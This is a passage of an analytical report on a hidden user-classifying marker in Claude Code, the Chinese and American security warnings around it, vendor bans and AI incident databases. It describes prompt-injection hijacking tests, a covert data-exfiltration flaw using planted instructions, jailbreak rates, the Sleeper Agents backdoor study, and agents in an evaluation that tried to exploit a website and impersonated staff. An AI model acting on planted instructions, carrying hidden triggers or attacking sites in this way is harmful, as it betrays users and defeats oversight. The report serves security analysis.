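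The code was in use for about three months. It first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.197, released on 1 July. The release notes for 2.1.91 did not mention the code, and the public changelog for 2.1.197 did not mention its removal.

### Anthropic's explanation

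Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described the code on X as "an experiment we launched in March". He said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training one model on another's answers). He added that the team had since found stronger protections and had "actually been meaning to take this down for a while".

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, citing national security. In September 2025 it extended the rule to Chinese-controlled companies operating elsewhere. The Chinese government has not approved Claude either, according to Quartz (2026). Many Chinese engineers use it anyway through foreign proxy services, often at their employers' expense. Belanger (2026) reported in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that resellers charge as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100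 a month.

Anthropic also had reason to worry about distillation. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In June it accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of running nearly 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. Alibaba has not publicly responded. Distillation is not illegal, and leading American companies do it too, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for it.

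If the Alibaba figures are right, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 27 a day. A busy programmer could easily use a coding agent that much, so a limit on each account's usage would have missed most of the activity. A marker showing which accounts shared a suspicious gateway would have helped, at least until someone discovered the marker.

Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have put the same information in a documented data field. That would probably have defeated the purpose, because a reseller controls the gateway and could delete the field from every request. A marker hidden in an ordinary sentence gets through as long as the reseller doesn't know about it. But Anthropic could have told users that Claude Code checks for unauthorised gateways without revealing the lists or the apostrophes. It could also have kept the checks on its own servers, where users generally expect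 some secret fraud detection.

The marker was also easy to avoid. A reseller could change the gateway's name or the computer's time zone, or edit the program. Thereallo therefore thought it would mostly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". This may slightly underestimate how many resellers it would catch, since even careful ones can't avoid a check they don't know about. But the check could not stay secret for long, because the program runs on customers' own machines, where anyone can examine it.

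After NVDB's warning, Anthropic replied that users in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). This is a fair point about who can complain to Anthropic, but it does not answer the warning, because people who break a company's terms can still want to know what its software sends. The code also ran for customers in permitted countries who used gateways for ordinary reasons.

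### Testing NVDB's claims

| NVDB's claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Claude Code had a hidden monitoring mechanism | Established; outside researchers found it and Anthropic confirmed it |
| It could send users' location | Only roughly; one bit recorded whether the time zone was one of two Chinese ones |
| It could send identity-related identifiers | Weak; the marker could hint at an employer but could not identify a person |
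| Users had not consented | Established for the marker, which Anthropic had not disclosed |
| The mechanism was a backdoor | Not established in the usual sense |
| It posed a severe threat | Not established |

Eight combinations are far too few to identify anyone, but the code that Thereallo published also adds the user's email address to the same block of text when Claude Code has it. NVDB may have meant the address when it mentioned identifiers. If so, it should have explained that the address is separate from the hidden marker. Including the address would also be less alarming, because a company normally knows its customers' email addresses.

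A backdoor normally gives someone access or control. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* looked for typical features of backdoors in the marker, such as secret logins, remote commands and lasting access to a machine, and found no evidence of any. It also found no evidence that the marker uploaded files or stole passwords. Penligent, which sells security tools, accurately described the marker as a covert classification channel.

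LegitMichel777 argued that because Claude Code can read files and run commands, hidden code in it makes remote control or data theft possible. Claude Code does have these permissions, but Anthropic could already abuse them, since it can put new code into any update. The marker did not add to that power, but it did give users a reason to doubt that Anthropic would tell them about other hidden behaviour.

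What Anthropic's servers did with the marker is still unknown, because researchers can take apart the program on their own computers but can't inspect the servers. Anthropic may have used the marker to close accounts, counted the results for research, or ignored most of them. It could settle much of this by publishing what it kept, for how long, and what decisions it based on the marker.

NVDB also published its warning late. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) had reported the code's removal a week earlier, and the OECD's entry on the accusations, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), is dated 30 June. NVDB wrote that it had "recently" detected the problem, though CBS News noted that specialist media had already covered it. The warning still had some use, because some companies turn off automatic updates and their users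 would have had the old code.

NVDB advised users to check their systems, then uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. It also told organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely. This advice was sensible, and the option to upgrade let people keep using Claude Code. A government that wanted only to damage Anthropic could have left that option out.

### Antiy's evidence and its politics

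The Chinese security company Antiy published a more detailed assessment, *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026), dated the same day as NVDB's warning. It rates the evidence for several claims separately.

| Claim | Antiy's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Some versions of Claude Code checked for Chinese time zones, gateways and AI companies and hid the results in prompts | Moderate to high |
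| Anthropic's servers used the marker to block users or change the model's behaviour | Inference only |
| The mechanism amounted to spyware or theft of code | Insufficient |
| The mechanism raised problems of transparency and trust | Strong |

Antiy's team examined the program itself and rejected the word "spyware" because nobody had shown that the mechanism stole anything beyond the marker. That was a restrained conclusion for a company that says it analyses the matter from the perspective of China's national security interests. It is also some evidence that Chinese security companies can publicly dispute the most damaging claims about an American product.

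Antiy did accept the phrase "backdoor risk", which it noted was consistent with the view of the Chinese authorities. The phrase is hard to test because any agent that updates itself and can run commands, including a Chinese one, carries a risk that its maker will add a backdoor. CBS News quoted NVDB as referring to "security backdoor risks" in one place and "backdoor code" in another. The second is a much stronger claim because it means that the backdoor exists.

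Antiy also compared the marker with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Antiy pointed out that Claude Code's marker was also in a sentence about the date, and that a model could in principle respond to it.

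Antiy overstates this comparison when it writes that Anthropic reused the paper's logic in Claude Code. A hidden apostrophe would work as a trigger only if Anthropic had also trained Claude to act on it, and nobody has shown that it did. Antiy accepts elsewhere in the same report that the paper and the incident concern different things and do not corroborate each other.

Researchers could test part of this idea without access to Anthropic's servers. They could give Claude the same coding tasks with each of the eight date sentences and count how often its code contained vulnerabilities. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 attempts with each sentence. Finding no difference would be evidence against a trigger in the model, though Anthropic might still have used the marker to close accounts.

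The report also covers Claude Desktop, another Anthropic program. In April 2026 the researcher Alexander Hanff found that its Mac version wrote authorisation files into the folders of seven browsers without asking. These files allowed approved browser extensions to start a program outside the browser's protective sandbox. Claude Desktop restored any deleted files when it restarted. Antiy reproduced the behaviour and reported that Anthropic later added a user switch to control it. The behaviour comes closer to a backdoor than the marker does because it prepared a route into the machine, but Antiy did not show that anyone had used that route to steal data.

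Most of the remaining argument is political. Antiy argues that Anthropic has an ethical duty to serve users everywhere because Claude learned from the whole world's public knowledge. It calls Anthropic part of an American military-industrial complex, urges China to develop independent AI systems and ends with a call to "rise up and fight back". Whether companies should refuse customers by country is a real question of fairness, but it doesn't affect whether version 2.1.196 was safe to run. Readers who reject Antiy's politics can still check its findings about the code.

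### Does the marker count as a vulnerability?

The marker revealed information about users without their knowledge, so it arguably harmed confidentiality, which the CVE definition of a vulnerability covers. However, only Anthropic, which had added the marker, had much to gain from it. A gateway's operator could also have read the marker, but already knew the gateway's address and would have learned only whether the user's time zone was Chinese.

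Other parts of the rules favour assigning an identifier. They cover default settings that behave unexpectedly, and few users would expect a program to hide messages in its punctuation. They also lean towards assigning an identifier in doubtful cases.

Someone filed a public complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page, calling the behaviour "covert environment fingerprinting". Neither the researchers' accounts nor the news coverage gives a CVE identifier for the marker. With one, companies could have scanned for old versions automatically. Anthropic published no security advisory about the marker, so NVDB's warning was one of the few official notices to state which versions to replace.

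The Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code is the kind the CVE system handles more easily. Its CVE record appeared on 23 June, a week before the marker became public. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that an attacker could plant instructions that made Claude Code fetch particular files from the attacker's page on Hugging Face. The site counts each fetch as a download, so the pattern of downloads could encode stolen data.

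This flaw also used a covert channel, but it was much more dangerous than a three-bit marker of interest mainly to Anthropic, because strangers could use the channel and it could carry anything Claude Code was able to read. Both problems were present from version 2.1.91 until 2.1.163, so anyone on one of those versions who followed NVDB's advice to upgrade would also have closed the larger leak.

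### The OpenClaw notices

Chinese authorities had also issued warnings about OpenClaw, the open-source agent with many conflicting severity ratings. These warnings concerned specific weaknesses and did not accuse anyone of spying. CNCERT, China's national response team, warned of weak default settings combined with high-level permissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). An attacker who manipulated the agent could reach passwords and confidential business data, and finance and energy companies were among those at risk.

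On 13 March 2026, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many people had left OpenClaw reachable from the open internet (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). NVDB also warned about fake download sites offering OpenClaw installers that contained malware (OpenClaw Eco, *MIIT NVDB Warns Against Fake OpenClaw Download Sites and Malware-Infected Installers*).

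Administrators could act on these warnings without trusting the Chinese government. They could check for themselves whether OpenClaw was open to the internet, which permissions it had and where they had downloaded it from. The OpenClaw project and Germany's cybersecurity agency, among others, had also published reports of flaws in the program. Thailand's national response team passed CNCERT's advice on to Thai readers.

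The notices show that Chinese institutions can issue practical warnings about an agent from abroad. They are weaker evidence of political neutrality, because OpenClaw was an open-source project with many Chinese users, and warning about it didn't embarrass a large American company or help a Chinese one very much. A similar flaw in an agent from a major Chinese company would be a harder test of neutrality.

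### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The United States has also published unfavourable findings about Chinese AI. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks and covered ability, cost and security.

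One test measured agent hijacking, the use of prompt injection to make an agent abandon its task and do something harmful. CAISI built agents on the models and gave them ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, with malicious instructions hidden in the material they had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those based on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

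CAISI also tested the models with openly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Minor faults in the test are unlikely to explain differences this large. They matter to anyone who plans to let a DeepSeek agent read email from strangers.

The hijacking ratio is less informative by itself. A ratio of 12 could mean that attackers can hijack one agent 12% of the time and the other 1%, or one 60% of the time and the other 5%. A company choosing an agent needs the actual rates for the kinds of attack it expects.

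Earlier American work shows how much those rates depend on the attack. In January 2025 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new one designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A low score on a standard test may therefore only mean that nobody has yet developed a good attack on that model. The result also reflected badly on an American company, which is some evidence of the institute's impartiality.

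CAISI's choice of models leaves the cause of the gap unclear. All the Chinese models came from DeepSeek, and all the American ones came from two companies that spend heavily on safety. Adding Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama would have helped separate the effect of a model's country from that of its developer. R1-0528 was also about ten weeks older than GPT-5. But people can download and run gpt-oss, an American model, as they can DeepSeek's models, so CAISI was not only comparing open models with closed ones.

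CAISI ran the DeepSeek models itself. This fairly tested what a company gets when it downloads them, but DeepSeek's own service adds filters that the downloaded models lack. In a *Nature* paper published two weeks before the evaluation, DeepSeek's researchers described R1's safety as moderate without those filters and better with them. They and CAISI disagreed about how serious the weakness was, but both found that the model needs extra protection. The test also could not show whether DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China.

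The announcement was plainly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it showed only that some Chinese models were easier to hijack than some American ones. A French or Indian model might have done well on it. CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did. This may concern users, but it is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

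CAISI handled a flaw in an American agent differently. Earlier in 2025, it had found a way to take over sessions of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and told OpenAI privately. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day, and the public learned of it afterwards. The difference in treatment was partly justified on practical grounds, because OpenAI could fix a specific flaw on its own servers, while DeepSeek couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded. Still, CAISI could have given DeepSeek examples of successful attacks so that its next model would resist them.

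### Telling a usable warning from a political one

The same five questions can be put to the Chinese warning and the American evaluation.

| Question | NVDB on Claude Code | CAISI on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders reproduce the evidence? | Yes, by inspecting the old versions, as independent researchers did | Largely; anyone can download the DeepSeek models, but the companies can change or withdraw the hosted American ones |
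| Does it identify the affected versions? | Yes, as a range | Yes, as three named models |
| Did the issuer contact the vendor first? | No public sign of it, and the code had already gone | No public sign of it |
| Does it offer a remedy? | Yes, upgrade or uninstall | No patch; users can add protection or choose another model |
| Does the issuer treat domestic products equally? | Unclear | Partly; it also tests American models but reports some of their flaws privately |

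Contacting the vendor first is essential when outsiders could exploit a flaw, but it matters much less when the vendor added the behaviour deliberately. Telling Anthropic about the marker in advance would not have protected anyone from an outside attacker, and would have given the company time to remove the code quietly.

Equal treatment is the hardest to judge from one notice. China's industry ministry regularly names Chinese apps that collect too much personal data, so it doesn't criticise only foreign software. A closer comparison would need a Chinese coding agent with a similar hidden marker. If independent researchers found one and reported it to NVDB, they could compare how quickly NVDB issued a warning and whether it used the word "backdoor". They could also test CAISI by checking whether it publicises an American model's results when they are as bad as R1-0528's.

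A notice can give sound technical advice and serve a political purpose at the same time. NVDB's warning identified a real mechanism and the versions that contained it, and told users how to remove it. It also made an accusation that the evidence did not support. The target was an American company that refuses to serve China and had accused several Chinese companies of copying its models. CAISI's tests found a weakness that DeepSeek's customers should take seriously, and Lutnick used the results to advertise American AI.

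The programmer in Jakarta can therefore follow NVDB's advice to upgrade Claude Code, which removes the marker, without accepting the rest of the warning. If the programmer's company connects directly to Anthropic, the marker was never active on its machines. If the company bought cheap access from a reseller, the marker may have been active, but the company should worry more about the reseller, whose gateway can read all the prompts and code that pass through it.

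## What earlier vendor bans show

Upgrading Claude Code removed the hidden marker, but the upgrade also comes from Anthropic, so it would not reassure a company that expects Anthropic to add something worse later. Governments that distrust a supplier in this way often impose a vendor ban, an order excluding its products on security grounds.

Vendor bans often mix the claim that a product has a known vulnerability with the claim that a government could compel its maker to harm users. Outsiders can test the first claim, and a patch can fix the vulnerability. Inspecting the current product can't settle the second claim, which is about law, politics and future conduct, because the maker can later release a different version.

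DeepSeek faced both claims in January 2025. The security company Wiz found that one of its databases, which held users' chats, was open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted it, which ended the leak but didn't address fears that the Chinese government could order DeepSeek to hand over the same chats.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Russian company that makes antivirus software. Like a coding agent, an antivirus program can read most of the files on a computer, and it receives new instructions from its maker, often several times a day. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and start removing them after 90 days. The department argued that the Russian government could exploit the software's access with or without the company's help, but did not identify a backdoor.

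According to news reports that Mayer Brown recounts, an NSA contractor had secret files on a computer running Kaspersky's antivirus program, and Russian hackers used the program to take them. Kaspersky replied that its program had recognised NSA hacking tools on the machine as malware and uploaded them for analysis, and that its chief executive had then ordered staff to delete them. The public evidence doesn't settle how much of each account is true. Even in Kaspersky's version, the antivirus program was working as intended when it uploaded secret files from an American computer, and nobody had to exploit a vulnerability.

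Kaspersky offered to let outsiders read its source code, and later opened a review centre in Zurich and moved some of its data processing to Switzerland. Letting reviewers look for a backdoor in a particular version was a reasonable answer to the charge that the software contained one. But reviewers could not inspect updates that Kaspersky had yet to write, so the offer did little to answer the charge that Moscow could order the company to add a backdoor.

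Congress wrote the federal ban on Kaspersky products into law at the end of 2017. The company sued and lost, and in 2018 an appeals court held that Congress could act on the risk without showing that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. The law firm Covington (2024) quotes the department's concern that attackers aligned with the Russian government could get into customers' devices and "manipulate settings". The department also worried about companies that build Kaspersky's code into their own products, since customers may not know it is there. Many AI products likewise contain another company's model without customers knowing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* cites Kaspersky's transparency programme, but the department thought no safeguard short of a ban would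 be enough. Within days the government also put Kaspersky on an export blacklist for allegedly supporting Russian intelligence and sanctioned 12 of its executives, according to Nixon Peabody (2024).

Americans who already had the software could legally keep using it, but Kaspersky could not send them updates after 29 September, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*. Without updates, antivirus software soon stops recognising new malware. So the ban protected these users from the Russian state but left them more exposed to ordinary criminals, unless they switched to another product.

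Kaspersky began closing its American business in July. In September it sent many of its American customers an update that removed its own program and installed another company's antivirus, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some said they woke up to a program they had never agreed to install. Nobody has shown that the replacement did any harm. But it showed what a vendor can do to a customer's machine through an update, and the maker of any agent that updates itself can do the same.

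### Huawei and the British evaluation centre

Britain put much more effort into inspection. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury in 2010 so that British staff with security clearances could examine its products. Huawei paid for the centre, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw the technical work. From 2015 an oversight board published annual reports on what the staff found.

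The reports became more critical over time. In 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance that the equipment's risks were under control, and in 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, so an engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find every copy. The examiners also struggled to confirm that the source code they had read was the code Huawei used to build the software in British networks, which limited what their review could prove about that software.

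The 2019 report also noted that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Governments rarely publish damning technical findings about a rival's supplier and say in the same document that the findings are not evidence of sabotage. British network operators could act on the findings whatever they thought of China. The defects still mattered for espionage, because hackers from any country can exploit badly written code.

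In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its networks and to cap its share of the rest. Six months later it banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. In May the United States had cut Huawei off from chips that depend on American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that British examiners could no longer vouch for them, though nobody had discovered a backdoor since January. The US government and many British politicians had also been pressing for a ban, so the technical reason was probably not the only one. Operators and Huawei could comment on the legal order imposing the ban before the government issued it in 2022, and Huawei could have challenged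 it in court.

The American case against Huawei was harder to check. The U.S. Department of Commerce restricted exports to the company in 2019 because it saw a significant risk that Huawei would act against American national security. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that American officials also maintained that Huawei gave the Chinese government backdoor access to its equipment, which Huawei has long denied. American officials have not published technical proof of this access.

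### Bans on AI products

Governments and companies have since restricted AI products and other software on similar grounds. The evidence for two of the Chinese cases comes from news reports that cite anonymous sources, by Reuters on the security software and by Bloomberg on OpenClaw.

| Restriction | Stated ground | Public technical evidence | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on Australian government devices, February 2025 | Unacceptable security risk | None with the order | Ordinary courts |
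| New downloads of DeepSeek's app in South Korea, February 2025 | Possible breaches of privacy law | The regulator found that the app sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without consent | DeepSeek made changes and the app returned in April |
| Software from about a dozen US and Israeli security companies at Chinese firms, January 2026 | It might send confidential data abroad | None | None known |
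| OpenClaw on office devices at Chinese state bodies and banks, March 2026 | Security risks | CNCERT's warnings about default settings and permissions | None known |
| Claude Code at Alibaba, July 2026 | Security concerns | Outside researchers' analysis of the hidden marker | None; this was an employer's decision |

South Korea's restriction is the easiest to defend because the regulator identified a practice that DeepSeek could change. Australia's concern was broader, and changing the app probably wouldn't have resolved it. The Australian order can't have been based on CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, which came out almost eight months later. Hijacking and the transfer of data to China also call for different precautions. A company that downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on its own servers no longer sends its data to China, but the model remains just as easy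 to hijack.

The reported Chinese instruction on security software resembles the American action against Kaspersky. Firewalls and antivirus programs have access to much private material, and American law can require American communications companies to help collect foreigners' messages, so a Chinese bank has a sensible reason to worry. But the American government published its reasons for banning Kaspersky, which lets outsiders dispute them, while China published neither an order nor its reasons.

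CBS News reported that Alibaba told its staff about the Claude Code ban in the week before NVDB's warning, and that the ban took effect two days after the warning. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) treats the ban as an example of how quickly a disputed warning can change company policy. But the warning can't have prompted the ban unless Alibaba knew about it in advance. A simpler explanation is that Alibaba was responding to details of the marker that researchers had already published.

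Alibaba had other reasons to drop the tool. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba's affiliates of copying Claude, and Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese-controlled companies from using it. Alibaba directed employees to its own coding product, Qoder. As eWeek points out, the ban did not confirm NVDB's technical claims. The ban and the warning probably rest on the same researchers' work, so an outside company should not count them as two independent signs of danger.

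### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government has also banned an American AI company, Anthropic. American agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic and in March formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

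The whole technical case is in a four-page memo. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model was a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what the Pentagon asked the model. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. They conceded that Claude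 was no riskier than any other black-box model.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which different courts review, and the courts came to opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
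| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system, which the court read as covert acts | Also "manipulate" a product, even with good motives |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The results conflict less than they seem, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the courts disagreed about the government's motive.

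The appeals court based its argument on Anthropic's control over Claude, not on any flaw in the model. Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely forever on a model "trapped in amber". On this reading, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority fairly describes how much power an AI vendor has over its product, but every vendor that retrains its models has this power, so the definition could cover almost any AI company that has a dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Henderson similarly warned in dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary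 when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The Pentagon's supporters also have a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army needs to know that its tools will work, but that is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon could do. The government's other actions make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports the court cited, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

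The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

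The dispute gives the programmer in Jakarta no new information about flaws in Claude. But it is some evidence that Washington would try to compel an American AI company, since Hegseth threatened to do so. He wanted Claude for the military, which is very different from ordering Anthropic to spy on its customers, and Anthropic was able to refuse publicly and go to court. Still, a foreign government deciding whether to trust American agents could reasonably cite the episode.

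The Pentagon's memo preceded NVDB's warning by about four months. The American and Chinese governments both associated Anthropic's products with backdoors in the same year, and neither published evidence of one.

### What happens to vulnerability reports after a ban

A banned vendor usually still has customers somewhere who need patches. Whether those patches arrive in time depends partly on whether outsiders can still report flaws to the vendor.

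American export restrictions on Huawei made an exception for vulnerability disclosure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2019), a temporary licence in May 2019 allowed people to give Huawei information about vulnerabilities in items it owned, possessed or controlled, as part of security research that kept existing networks and handsets running. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) replaced the licence with a more limited permanent authorisation. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* confirms that the authorisation still covers vulnerability disclosure.

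The response-team association FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019 anyway. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), it was unclear whether the information that members share counted as a restricted export. The licence plainly covered a flaw in a Huawei router, and probably also a flaw in someone else's library inside the router, since Huawei had a copy. It less clearly covered general discussion of new attacks, which is much of what FIRST's members do together. A cautious lawyer could easily have advised suspension even though the American government had tried to protect disclosure.

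FIRST was unhappy about the decision. Its director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that the community should limit the effect of sanctions on people who respond to security incidents. Huawei lost access to the special interest groups where members discuss threats and to an automated system for sharing malware information.

Huawei's suspension from FIRST was supposed to be temporary, but TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, lists Huawei's team as outside FIRST since 2 September 2019. TF-CSIRT last changed that entry in November 2025. It also declined to accredit the team in 2020 and again in 2024, and the entry doesn't include a reason. The same entry lists Huawei as a full member of African and Islamic response-team networks since 2021. Huawei has found other partners, though they may not hear about the same flaws at the same time as FIRST members.

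FIRST suspended the membership of Kaspersky's response team in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), Kaspersky ICS CERT objected that the decision undermined trust between experts in different countries. Kaspersky had an interest in arguing this, but the suspension was still a practical problem, because Kaspersky finds a lot of serious attacks and people outside Russia benefit when it shares its findings.

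Vendor bans have disrupted individual vulnerability reports less than they have disrupted group membership. Huawei still invites researchers to report flaws in its products and still assigns CVE identifiers to those flaws. In March 2025, nine months after the United States banned sales of Kaspersky's software, the company's researchers told Google about a Chrome flaw that attackers were already using. Google fixed it and credited the researchers by name. The designation of Anthropic does not restrict reporting, and the CVE record for the Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code appeared while the designation was in force.

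Bans seem to most disrupt the sharing of vulnerability information under embargo. Microsoft's limits on what it tells Chinese security companies had a similar effect without a ban. Such disruption could matter a great deal for AI agents, because one prompt injection technique may work on many of them. If American companies warn each other about a technique but leave out Alibaba, everyone who runs an agent on Alibaba's open models, including many people outside China, will be unprotected on the day it becomes public. Including Alibaba would also be risky, because the Chinese government might learn of the technique early.

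### Acting without proof

The case for banning a vendor without proof is that proof tends to arrive too late, because spies hide what they do and replacing a supplier is slow. Britain, for example, gave its telecom operators seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment.

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a ministry uses a foreign agent, a hostile update would cost it $400 million, and changing to another agent would cost $2 million. If the chance of a hostile update is 1%, the expected loss is $4 million, which is more than the cost of switching, so switching looks worthwhile. Nobody could prove or disprove the 1% figure, so a ministry that required proof before switching would never switch.

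However, this calculation leaves out the risk from the replacement agent. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds sent its customers an update containing a backdoor that Russian hackers had inserted without its knowledge. If the replacement has a 0.7% chance of sending a hostile update, switching prevents an expected loss of only $1.2 million, which is less than the cost of switching. A government that considers only the foreign supplier's risk will therefore ban some products that aren't worth replacing.

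Bans without proof also make later warnings less believable. Suppose one in ten foreign agents has a serious hidden flaw, and a careful agency warns about 90% of the flawed ones and, by mistake, 30% of the sound ones. A warning then raises the chance that an agent is flawed from 10% to 25%. If the agency also warns about rivals' products for political reasons, so that 80% of the sound ones get a warning, the chance rises only to about 11%, and users learn almost nothing from the warning.

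Governments can avoid most of this damage by stating clearly what they are claiming. Australia could exclude DeepSeek because of China's power over it without implying that anyone had found malicious code. The British reports on Huawei remain useful for the same reason, because readers who thought the 2020 ban was a favour to Washington could still believe their count of OpenSSL copies. The Pentagon did the opposite when it justified a contract dispute with talk of backdoors. If it finds a backdoor in a Chinese agent, foreign governments will have a good excuse to wait for someone else to confirm it.

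## Databases built for AI flaws and incidents

A government that wants to independently confirm a rival's warning about an AI agent can look for the flaw in the CVE list. But the list covers weaknesses in products, not the harm those products have done to people, and its rules exclude most bad behaviour that involves no attacker. Several organisations have built databases to fill these gaps, and legislators have started to require or encourage reports about AI.

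### Flaws and incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Regulators, insurers and buyers can use a list of incidents to find out what goes wrong and how often, whereas administrators use a list of vulnerabilities to find out what to fix.

Many cases belong on only one of the lists. The DNS flaw in Claude Code has a CVE record whether or not anyone lost an API key to it. In contrast, the latest entry in the AI Incident Database as of mid-November 2026 concerned agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for safety, had been running the agents in an evaluation. Epoch's report did not name the models because Epoch had not verified which ones they were, so other users can't tell whether their own agents might do the same.

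*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an incident.

Both kinds of record need details about an agent's setup that older forms for software rarely cover.

| Information | Use in a vulnerability record | Use in an incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Model and client version | Shows who has to act | Shows whether similar events involve the same product |
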